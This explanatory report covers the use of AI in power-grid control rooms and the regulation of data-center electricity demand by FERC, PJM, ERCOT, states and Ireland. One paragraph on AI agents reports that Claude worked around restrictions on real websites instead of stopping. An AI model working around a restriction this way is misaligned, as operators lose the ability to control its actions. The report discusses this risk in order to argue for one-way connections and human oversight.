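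The 2020 competition had two tracks. In one, an opponent disconnected important lines without warning. In the other, agents faced mixes of wind and solar power that varied from test to test. An agent that did nothing scored 0, and the maximum was 100. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with about 59 points against the opponent and only about 26 with the changing energy mix. With a score as low as 26, the winning agent must have blacked out the grid in many of the test weeks.

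Baidu's agent used a neural network to narrow thousands of possible actions to a few, then tried those in a simulator before choosing one. The 2022 winner, from the Austrian company enliteAI, combined learning with a search through possible sequences of moves, as game-playing programs do. Both relied on a physics simulator to check the neural network's output. The competition's simulator closely matched the test grid, but a control room's model of the real grid is less accurate, particularly for data centers whose owners haven't shared their settings.

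Agents typically failed when the grid was already heavily loaded and then lost a line. In that situation, a switching action that does no immediate harm may still leave no way to prevent a failure an hour later. In 2023 the organizers also scored agents on whether they warned the operator that they were likely to fail. Giving such warnings is probably a better goal than full autonomy, because a program that runs the grid well on ordinary days and detects situations it can't handle would be valuable even if it never handled an emergency.

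### The case that AI makes grids safer

Human operators also make mistakes, as they did in the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where several power lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. The local utility's alarm software had failed without anyone noticing, so its operators didn't realize how weak their grid had become until it was too late. A program that compared readings from several sources might have detected both the failed alarms and the lines that had shut off.

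The argument for using AI is strongest for checks that nobody makes today. ERCOT can't study every combination of failures in real time. A fast neural network could scan all of them and pass the few hundred most dangerous to a conventional solver. It would miss some, but staff would still see more dangers than they do now. A mistake would do little harm because the network wouldn't control anything.

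Most pricing anomalies in ERCOT's real-time market came from wrong input data, and some could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool to catch them and says early results are good. It has also proposed models that would learn how loads behave during disturbances and trace oscillations to their source. Both uses would address gaps that the load losses in Virginia exposed.

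Human operators, like machines, are weak at handling rare emergencies. Many never restart a grid after a real blackout during their careers, and they rely on drills. A program can practice on millions of simulated emergencies, read hundreds of alarms at once, and work through a night shift without tiring. A fair evaluation would therefore compare operators who use the software with operators who don't, rather than expect the software to be perfect. Khan (2026) reports in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM board member Le Xie urged the industry to approach AI with "responsible optimism".

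The case for using AI is convincing for forecasting, screening and error detection. For advice in an emergency, the case rests mostly on AI's potential, because no operator has published results from a real emergency. The competition scores are evidence against using AI for unsupervised control.

### Rare emergencies, false data and lost practice

Twenty years of five-minute readings contain about 2.1 million examples for training a model, but perhaps only two or three severe emergencies. The records of those emergencies are also distorted, because when utilities cut off customers, meters show the power people received, not the power they wanted. A model trained on the Texas readings from February 2021 would therefore learn that demand fell during the worst of the freeze. Engineers can estimate the missing demand and simulate more emergencies, but neither method covers equipment whose behavior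 nobody has measured. ERCOT says much of its own data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and that fixing this should be its top priority.

Attackers can exploit a forecasting model through its inputs, without breaking into a control room. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) showed that false temperatures from an online weather service could push demand forecasts up or down, even if the attacker didn't know how the model worked. In the paper's simulations, the errors raised costs and could lead to load shedding. Comparing several weather sources is an inexpensive defense, provided they don't all draw on the same data.

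CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found a growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterward. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop. Grid operators could be more vulnerable, because doctors work without AI fairly often, while an operator may need manual skills once in ten years. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in their "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

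If many operators buy the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose two neighboring regions each have a 5% chance of badly underestimating demand in a cold snap. If their forecasts are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.25%. If they share one model, it could be close to 5%. When both underestimate demand, neither would have power to spare for the other. Shared software can also fail outright, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

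AI agents add a risk that older software didn't have, because they can look for a way around a rule that blocks their task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and none of the incidents involved a power grid, but they suggest that telling an agent not to touch a breaker is weak protection. CISA and its partners recommend sending data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. A one-way connection still works if the agent ignores its instructions.

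### Restarting the grid with AI that needs the grid

An AI system hosted in a data center depends on the grid it is meant to help. The problem is most serious after a total blackout.

Most large power plants need outside electricity to run the pumps and fans that get them started. After a blackout, operators therefore begin with units that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants and small diesel or gas generators. They use these to power a line to a larger plant, then reconnect customers in small blocks to avoid dragging the frequency down. Once several areas are running, operators match their frequencies and join them. AI could suggest the order of these steps and predict how much power each neighborhood will draw when heaters and refrigerators all start together.

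To get that advice, the control room needs a working data center and communications link, and often a login service hosted elsewhere. Large data centers typically store enough fuel for a day or two, while many mobile phone sites have batteries for only a few hours. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, mobile service failed across wide areas, and Spain took about 16 hours to restore its transmission grid. A data center with two days of fuel would have outlasted that blackout, but a grid operator might not have been able to connect to it.

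Each added dependency lowers the chance that the whole chain works. If the data center, the link, the login service and the control room's own computers each have a 95% chance of lasting through the blackout, the chance that all four last is about 81% (0.95^4). The 95% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes independent failures, but in a real blackout a lack of power or fuel could stop several at once.

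After a blackout, a data center whose backup generators run out of fuel may wait a long time for grid power. A common rule in restoration is to add load in steps of no more than 5% of the generating capacity already running. Under that rule, 6,000 MW of capacity would have to be running before a 300 MW data center could be reconnected in one step. The data center could be reconnected in smaller steps, but hospitals, water plants and the power plants themselves would have higher priority.

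Hosting the AI in another region solves part of the problem. A blackout in Texas wouldn't shut down a data center in Virginia, because the two are on separate grids, but the communications links inside Texas could still fail. It would be more reliable to run a copy on the control center's own computers, powered in an outage by its batteries and generators. A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly 10 kW, which a control center's generator could easily supply. The local model might be less capable than the best cloud model, and the operator would have to keep it up to date. CISA and its partners tell buyers to ask whether a product can work on site, or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

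A local copy of the AI could still crash or give bad advice, so staff need to practice restarting the grid without it. No grid operator is known to need a hosted AI model for a restart today, and NERC's standards already require restoration plans and backup arrangements for control centers. Utilities can therefore avoid the circular dependence, but doing so will be much easier before they build their procedures around the software.

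### Attackers with AI

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau didn't say which US agencies were among the targets. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to numerous attacks with automated AI tools, including some at infrastructure organizations.

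The FBI's warning centers on ARTEX, a free program for testing computer security that criminals began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX automates an attack from the first scan of a network to the theft of data. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise. It also cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, 90% of which were first seen after the program was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the pages belong to legitimate researchers, so the count doesn't measure attacks.

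None of these accounts describes an attack on a power grid or a resulting blackout. Earlier attacks show what AI could make easier. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three Ukrainian utilities, hackers took over control computers and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, which lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing power. Many of the sites had weak login protection, which automated tools are well suited to finding at hundreds of small sites. Causing a wide blackout still takes knowledge of a particular grid, though AI may make that knowledge easier to get.

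According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI wants organizations to contain such attacks automatically. This makes sense for office computers, because a person may respond too slowly. Control centers need more care, because automatically isolating the wrong server could leave operators unable to monitor the grid. Utilities would have to decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect.

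### Rules for AI in control rooms

NERC has no standard written specifically for AI. Its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats the software as an aid to operators, who stay responsible for decisions. Existing standards already require certified people in the control room positions that affect reliability. NERC's cybersecurity standards also make it hard to run critical systems in the cloud, and ERCOT says some definitions may need revision before it can do so. ERCOT considers this a barrier because large models usually run in the cloud. But it also pushes operators to host AI on site, which protects them in a blackout.

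In voluntary joint guidance, CISA and its partners ask owners to involve a person before AI changes how equipment is controlled, to log what the AI does, and to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control.

The EU's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and security. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027.

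The category may be narrower than it sounds, because the law's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A program that detects dangerous overloads and cuts load to relieve them would probably qualify. A demand forecast probably wouldn't, and a program that sets the output of every power plant might not either, although its mistakes could do more harm.

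## Regulations and contracts tried so far, and their results

Governments, grid operators and companies have tried to manage data center demand by changing how fast sites connect to the grid, who loses power first in a shortage, how new supply gets built, who pays for it, and whether developers may build new data centers. Most of these measures are too new to have measurable results.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Observed result |
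|---|---|---|
| New grid services for data centers beside power plants, PJM | FERC set terms in June 2026 | None published |
| One study for large loads and power plants, PJM | Proposed in November 2026 | None |
| Cutting new large loads first, Texas | Law since 2025 | ERCOT counts the cuts in its plans, but has not tested them at scale |
| Cutting new large loads first, PJM | FERC rejected most of it in October 2026 | None |
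| Backstop purchase of new capacity, PJM | Delayed, then revised | No purchases yet |
| Federal orders to keep old plants open | In force | Plants stayed open at added cost |
| Minimum-payment tariffs | In force or approved in several states | Requests fell sharply at AEP Ohio |
| Company pledges to cover costs | Voluntary | No independent accounting |
| Limits on new connections around Dublin | In force from 2021, new rules since December 2025 | Data centers' electricity use kept rising |

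### The line between federal and state power

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of electricity to companies that will resell it. States regulate sales to final customers, local distribution lines and the choice of power plants. The law firm Blank Rome (2025) adds that states keep any power that Congress did not expressly give FERC.

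A large data center falls under both state and federal authority. It is a retail customer, so the state decides what it pays its utility. But its electricity arrives over transmission lines that FERC regulates, and its demand raises prices in wholesale auctions.

In 2016, the Supreme Court ruled twice on the boundary between federal and state authority over electricity. It let FERC require wholesale markets to pay retail customers for reducing their demand, noting that FERC's rule allowed states to bar their customers from participating. It also struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a different price from the one PJM's capacity auction set. FERC's wholesale rules can therefore affect retail customers, and states can support power plants, as long as neither sets the rates that the other regulates.

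Procedure also limits FERC. When a grid operator proposes a rule, FERC can accept or reject it but can't substitute a very different one. To impose its own rule, FERC has to find that the existing rule is unreasonable and then decide what should replace it. This can take a year or more, so FERC often rejects part of a plan and encourages the operator to file a better plan.

### Connecting faster

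A data center beside a power plant can get much of its electricity without waiting for new transmission lines. The best-known early attempt at this was at Amazon's data center next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In November 2024, FERC refused to let the plant raise its direct deliveries to the site from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two utilities had objected that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers, because the data center would benefit from the grid without paying its share. In 2025, the plant's owner agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW over the grid instead.

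PJM still had no clear rules for co-location, so FERC ordered it to write some. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), issued on December 18, 2025, requires a co-located data center's supplier to choose one of three transmission services:

- Full network service covers the site's whole load. While the site waits for grid upgrades, it can use an interim version that PJM may interrupt.
- Firm contract demand covers a fixed amount of grid power. The site must get the rest from its own plant.
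- Non-firm contract demand covers power that the site can draw only when the lines have room and the grid is not in an emergency.

Suppose a 500 MW data center has a 400 MW gas plant beside it. With full service, PJM plans for 500 MW, which would cost about $59 million a year at the latest capacity price. A firm contract for 100 MW lowers the cost to about $12 million, but automatic controls must limit the site to 100 MW from the grid if the gas plant fails. With non-firm service, the site pays no capacity charge because PJM doesn't plan to serve it in a shortage, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains. The net savings are smaller if the gas plant could otherwise have sold its capacity to PJM.

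The firm contracts last at least a year to discourage customers from buying firm service only when capacity is cheap. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) also describes an "anti-toggling" rule against switching back and forth to take advantage of the capacity market.

FERC also faulted PJM's treatment of generators on a customer's side of the meter. Under the old rules, a 200 MW data center with a 150 MW generator could count as 50 MW of load. If the generator failed, the site could suddenly need 200 MW from a grid that had bought reserves for 50 MW. In June 2026, FERC (2026) upheld most of its decision and set terms for the new services. National Law Review gives 50 MW as the threshold for the tighter rule. FERC told PJM to base it on the size of the load rather than the generator, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses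 Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

The main objection to co-location is that it may add no supply. If a data center takes 500 MW from an existing nuclear plant, everyone else has 500 MW less. FERC addressed part of this by requiring the plant's owner to pay for the resulting grid upgrades. The owner also can't withdraw capacity from the grid until the upgrades are in service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. These conditions protect the transmission system but don't replace the lost generation. Co-location improves the region's supply only when the plant is new or would otherwise have closed.

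In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to consider standard federal procedures for connecting loads larger than 20 MW to the grid. State regulators objected because they had been responsible for connecting retail customers. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their tariffs or explain how they would fix them, and it expressly declined to claim new authority over the connections, according to the law firm White & Case.

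*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC's decision fell short of what the Trump administration wanted but kept operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if operators didn't solve the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

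Besides addressing the missing application process in its order to PJM, FERC wants clearer information on the cost of grid upgrades for each large load, and a standard contract that makes the customer's supplier repay those costs. It also wants services for flexible loads that will limit their use of the grid, and clear terms for power plants that serve a nearby data center. The changes would apply to future arrangements, so a customer that has already signed a contract shouldn't have to start over.

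FERC cited the example of the Southwest Power Pool, which already has a process for large loads and a conditional service for those that can accept interruptions. Such a service gives a data center a direct reason to be flexible, since it can connect before every upgrade is ready. It also gives the operator some protection if the site can't cut its demand as promised, provided the operator can physically limit the site's power.

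The operators replied to FERC on November 16. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible loads, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five sets of reforms, so a developer active in several regions will probably still face different rules in each.

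A joint study of a data center and a power plant can avoid unnecessary grid upgrades. Suppose a 300 MW data center and a 300 MW power plant apply to connect at the same substation, whose line to the rest of the grid has 200 MW of spare capacity. Either project alone would overload the line by 100 MW, the data center by drawing power in and the plant by sending power out. When both are running, the plant supplies the data center, and almost no power from either project flows over the line.

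The result depends on both projects opening. If the developer cancels the plant, engineers have to repeat the study. If the plant breaks down, the data center must cut its load by at least 100 MW unless the utility has strengthened the line. PJM would also need to finish the studies on time, which it has often failed to do for generators. A one-year study would help developers find problems earlier, but a major line would still take years to build. FERC did not appear to have ruled on any of the November plans by early December.

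### Deciding who loses power first

The main rules in Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, apply to loads of 75 MW or more. If such a site connects after December 31, 2025, the utility must be able to cut power to it when ERCOT orders load shedding. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their load. The law exempts some critical industrial and natural gas sites.

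The law also lets ERCOT pay large customers that volunteer to reduce demand when given at least a day's notice. These planned reductions are separate from the compulsory cuts that come later in an emergency. A company that can delay computing at little cost can be paid to do so, while a company with urgent work can keep running unless the shortage becomes severe.

Supporters argue that the newest large customers should have their power cut first because their arrival tightens supply. A data center can plan for this by installing batteries or generators, whereas a household usually can't. Opponents object that the law treats identical data centers differently if one connected in 2025 and the other in 2026. They add that the law may increase diesel pollution, and that developers have to finance sites without knowing how often ERCOT will interrupt them.

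The evidence so far is limited because the mandatory cuts apply only to new sites, and nearly all the large loads operating in Texas in February 2026 had connected before the cutoff.

Senate Bill 6 was also supposed to discourage speculative requests. It requires customers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, prove that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The queue still more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026, with no sign yet of the large drop that followed AEP Ohio's tariff. That doesn't prove the rules failed, since regulators needed time to put them into effect and demand might have grown even faster without them.

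PJM proposed something similar in August 2026. Under its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), new loads of at least 50 MW that didn't bring enough new supply would reduce their grid use before other customers. PJM would tell each utility how much to cut, and states and utilities would choose the sites. The cuts would begin at the first of NERC's three emergency levels, much earlier than PJM's current step for backup generators.

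Under the plan, PJM would also have left these loads out when it calculated how much capacity to buy, starting with the capacity auction for 2029/2030. Suppose existing customers need 150 GW and new data centers without their own supply need another 10 GW. PJM would buy enough for the 150 GW, which would hold down the price for everyone, and serve the other 10 GW only when it had power to spare.

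On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan, including the rules for customers that bring their own new capacity. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Two small parts survived (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). The ruling left decisions about cutting power to data centers largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

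PJM has a good practical case for its plan. It is responsible for preventing a regional blackout and can see a shortage developing before any state can. It already orders utilities to cut load, and its plan would have let them choose which customers to cut. If PJM must treat a new 500 MW data center like any other load, households may have to share the effects of a shortage that the data center helped create.

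The case against the plan is also substantial. PJM would have entered two areas that states regulate, retail service and the choice of generation, by tying a retail customer's quality of service to whether it brought a power plant. Federal law also bars undue discrimination, so PJM needs a good reason to treat similar customers differently. PJM argued that new sites without their own supply make shortages more likely, but an older data center without its own supply adds just as much load on a hot afternoon.

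PJM could answer that utilities had time to plan for the older site. That argument is reasonable for a data center that opened 15 years ago but much weaker for one that opened a few months before the new rule. A rule covering both old and new sites would avoid the problem, but companies that had paid for firm service would object strongly.

FERC had already rejected a stricter option. PJM's independent market monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM could connect new data centers only when it could serve them reliably. In March 2026, FERC found that the monitor hadn't proved that PJM's rules were unreasonable or that PJM was violating them, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). RTO Insider reported that FERC was considering the same concerns in other cases.

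FERC accepts interruptible service when customers choose it. It approved non-firm service for co-located sites and asked PJM to develop similar options for other flexible loads. But if a data center refuses to be flexible and brings no supply, PJM can't make it wait or cut its power first under the plans FERC has considered, so the state has to act. PJM's 13 states could then each set a different rule for the same shortage.

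### Buying new supply

PJM's regular capacity auctions guarantee a price for only one year. Its separate backstop purchase, originally set at 6,831 MW, would give developers more certainty when deciding whether to build.

PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a plan to offer 15-year contracts, from June 2028 to May 2043, and pay each winning plant the price it bid. The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt per day, compared with $325 in the latest auction. Plants that could open early and at low cost would rank highest.

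Each contract would guarantee the plant's price by paying or collecting the difference between that price and the regular auction price. If a plant bid $500 and the auction price was $325, customers would pay an extra $175. If the auction price later rose to $550, the plant would pay back $50. The guarantee could let developers borrow more cheaply, but customers would take on the risk that demand and prices fall.

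At the maximum average price, 6,831 MW would cost:

6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.38 billion a year

Over 15 years, that comes to about $21 billion. Customers would have to buy some capacity anyway, so they would pay about $570 million a year more than at the $325 price.

PJM planned to reduce its procurement target when utilities or data centers signed contracts for new supply, so that it would not buy the same capacity twice. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) also subtracts from the target large loads that commit to reducing demand. Companies can therefore arrange their own power plants or agree to reduce demand instead of paying for the backstop.

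The dispute was mainly about who would pay. PJM planned to divide the cost among zones and rely on states to charge the large loads responsible, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). PJM acknowledged that success depended on states protecting their other retail customers. Suppose a zone owes $100 million, and new data centers caused 90% of the need but use only 20% of the zone's electricity. If the state divides the bill by electricity use, other customers pay $80 million.

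On September 29, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. Duwve, a lawyer who summarized the order, writes that FERC opened written hearings on how to divide the cost, when transmission owners could leave the arrangement, and how much collateral electricity suppliers had to post. FERC encouraged PJM to file a revised plan instead of waiting for the hearings to end. PJM then delayed the purchase, one day before it had planned to start taking offers.

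By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, or 9% of the original target (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum price, that would cost about $128 million a year instead of $1.38 billion.

The delay may therefore have saved customers from 15 years of payments for unneeded plants. But if the lower forecasts are wrong, PJM will have lost time it needed to build. Utilities have a new reason to forecast cautiously if higher forecasts leave their customers with more of the cost. The estimate shrank when someone might have to pay for it, as AEP Ohio's queue did, and it isn't clear how much of the drop reflects lower demand for electricity.

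Federal orders to keep old plants open work much faster. The Department of Energy has issued them for plants such as Eddystone Units 3 and 4 near Philadelphia, which can supply about 760 MW. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), the department answered challenges to its finding that PJM faced an emergency caused partly by a "shortage of facilities for the generation of electric energy."

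Critics object that emergency powers should cover sudden events, not a shortage that planners expect to last for years. Long-term orders also override decisions by owners, states and grid operators about which plants to keep open. The department can reply that a closed plant is hard to reopen, so an order issued during a heat wave would come too late.

The orders have kept the plants available. Whether that was worth the cost depends on how often the region would have run short of power without them. If a 760 MW plant runs during an emergency when PJM still has 3,000 MW to spare, it lowers the risk of a blackout but doesn't prevent one, so counting every hour the plant runs would greatly exaggerate its value.

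Someone also has to pay to keep open plants that can't cover their costs in the market. In the Midwest, FERC let grid operator MISO spread the cost of retaining two companies' plants across its northern and central regions, according to Utility Dive. This treats reliability as a shared benefit, but customers in a state that had planned well could object to paying for a plant that another state's utility wanted to close.

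### Making data centers pay

Minimum-payment tariffs help protect other customers from bearing the cost when a utility builds for a data center that uses less power than promised or never opens. AEP Ohio's tariff is the best test so far, and data centers' requests for power fell sharply after it took effect. Other states have adopted similar rules, but most are too recent to show how much they reduce requested load.

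In November 2025, Virginia's utility commission approved minimum charges for Dominion Energy customers of at least 25 MW, starting in 2027. A data center must commit for 14 years and pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85% of its contracted demand. It must also pay generation charges on at least 60%, which is 180 MW on a 300 MW contract. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because a utility can sell a power plant's output to someone else, but it may have no other use for a line to an empty data center.

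Indiana regulators approved contracts of about 12 years with 80% minimum payments for Indiana Michigan Power's largest new customers. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts data centers above 20 MW in their own customer class and requires contracts of at least ten years. The separate class makes it easier for regulators to assign new costs to data centers instead of averaging them with the costs of homes and shops.

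These rules work best for costs that a utility can trace to one customer, and are less effective when a data center raises power prices across a region. In PJM, a data center in Ohio can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, whose regulators can't change the Ohio tariff. FERC's December 2025 order leaves states in charge of dividing transmission costs among retail customers, as Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) explains. Protection for households can therefore differ from state to state.

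Minimum payments that are too high may drive away projects that would have lowered other customers' rates, while payments that are too low leave those customers paying for unused equipment. Regulators won't know whether they set the payments too high or too low until the first contracts have run for several years.

Technology companies have made their own promises. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. In February Anthropic said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its sites and cover the sites' estimated effect on consumers' prices. The White House pledge followed in March.

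The promises are useful because companies can act faster than regulators, and a utility can write them into a binding contract. Without such a contract, it is hard to check whether a company has kept them. It is easy to verify that a company paid for a substation, but compensating people for a regional price increase requires someone to estimate what the price would have been without the data center and to send the money to millions of customers of other utilities.

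A pledge to match a data center's yearly electricity use with new solar power would not solve the capacity problem either. Suppose a 300 MW site pays for 1,200 MW of solar farms, enough to match its yearly use. If PJM credits solar with 10% of its capacity, those farms count for only 120 MW, and the region still needs another 180 MW plus reserves. A more useful pledge would cover the site's needs during shortages, either with generation that can run then or by cutting the site's own demand.

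### Limiting where developers can build

Local governments usually control land use, though they can't set wholesale prices or plan a regional grid. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year pause on applications for new data centers after residents opposed a large project. Several counties in Georgia adopted temporary bans around the same time.

A pause gives officials time to write rules on noise, water, land and power. It can also keep developers from getting approval just before stricter rules take effect. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of US projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that total was delayed, and the figure doesn't measure how much electricity demand disappeared. A company that loses one site can apply in the next county, where it may use the same power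 plants and transmission lines.

Singapore paused most new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of limited land and power, then allowed a small number that met strict efficiency rules. The pause slowed growth in Singapore but moved some demand to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, where developers expanded rapidly. Low costs and plentiful land also attracted them to Johor. Malaysia had to supply power to many of the new sites.

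Ireland's experience is the most relevant for grids where data centers make up a large share of demand. In November 2021, its utility regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in a part of the grid with little spare capacity, whether it could supply its own power, and whether it could reduce demand in a shortage. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected the restriction to last until about 2028.

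Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose, from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The limit on new connection agreements did little to reduce load in its first few years because companies continued to fill sites that already had agreements, though load growth slowed from 20% in 2023 to about 10% in 2024. Some developers also sought gas connections to generate their own power, which would have eased strain on transmission lines but raised emissions.

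In December 2025, Ireland's regulator replaced its 2021 approach with national rules for new data centers. Larger sites must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity they request from the grid. This equipment must take part in the electricity market, so it can help other customers rather than sit idle until the data center loses power. Data centers must also meet 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, after a transition of up to six years.

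Ireland's rules require a 100 MW data center to have 100 MW of its own generation or storage. This is similar to the "bring your own new capacity" principle that FERC rejected in PJM. But Ireland's regulator oversees both connections and the electricity market, so it didn't face a conflict between federal and state authority.

Matching capacity megawatt for megawatt doesn't guarantee that power will be available, because a four-hour battery can't cover days of low wind in winter. Gas plants can run longer, but they would add to emissions and make Ireland more dependent on imported fuel. Developers say that having to buy a whole power plant makes Ireland less attractive than other countries. The first sites built under the new policy will show which equipment companies choose and whether it runs when power is short.
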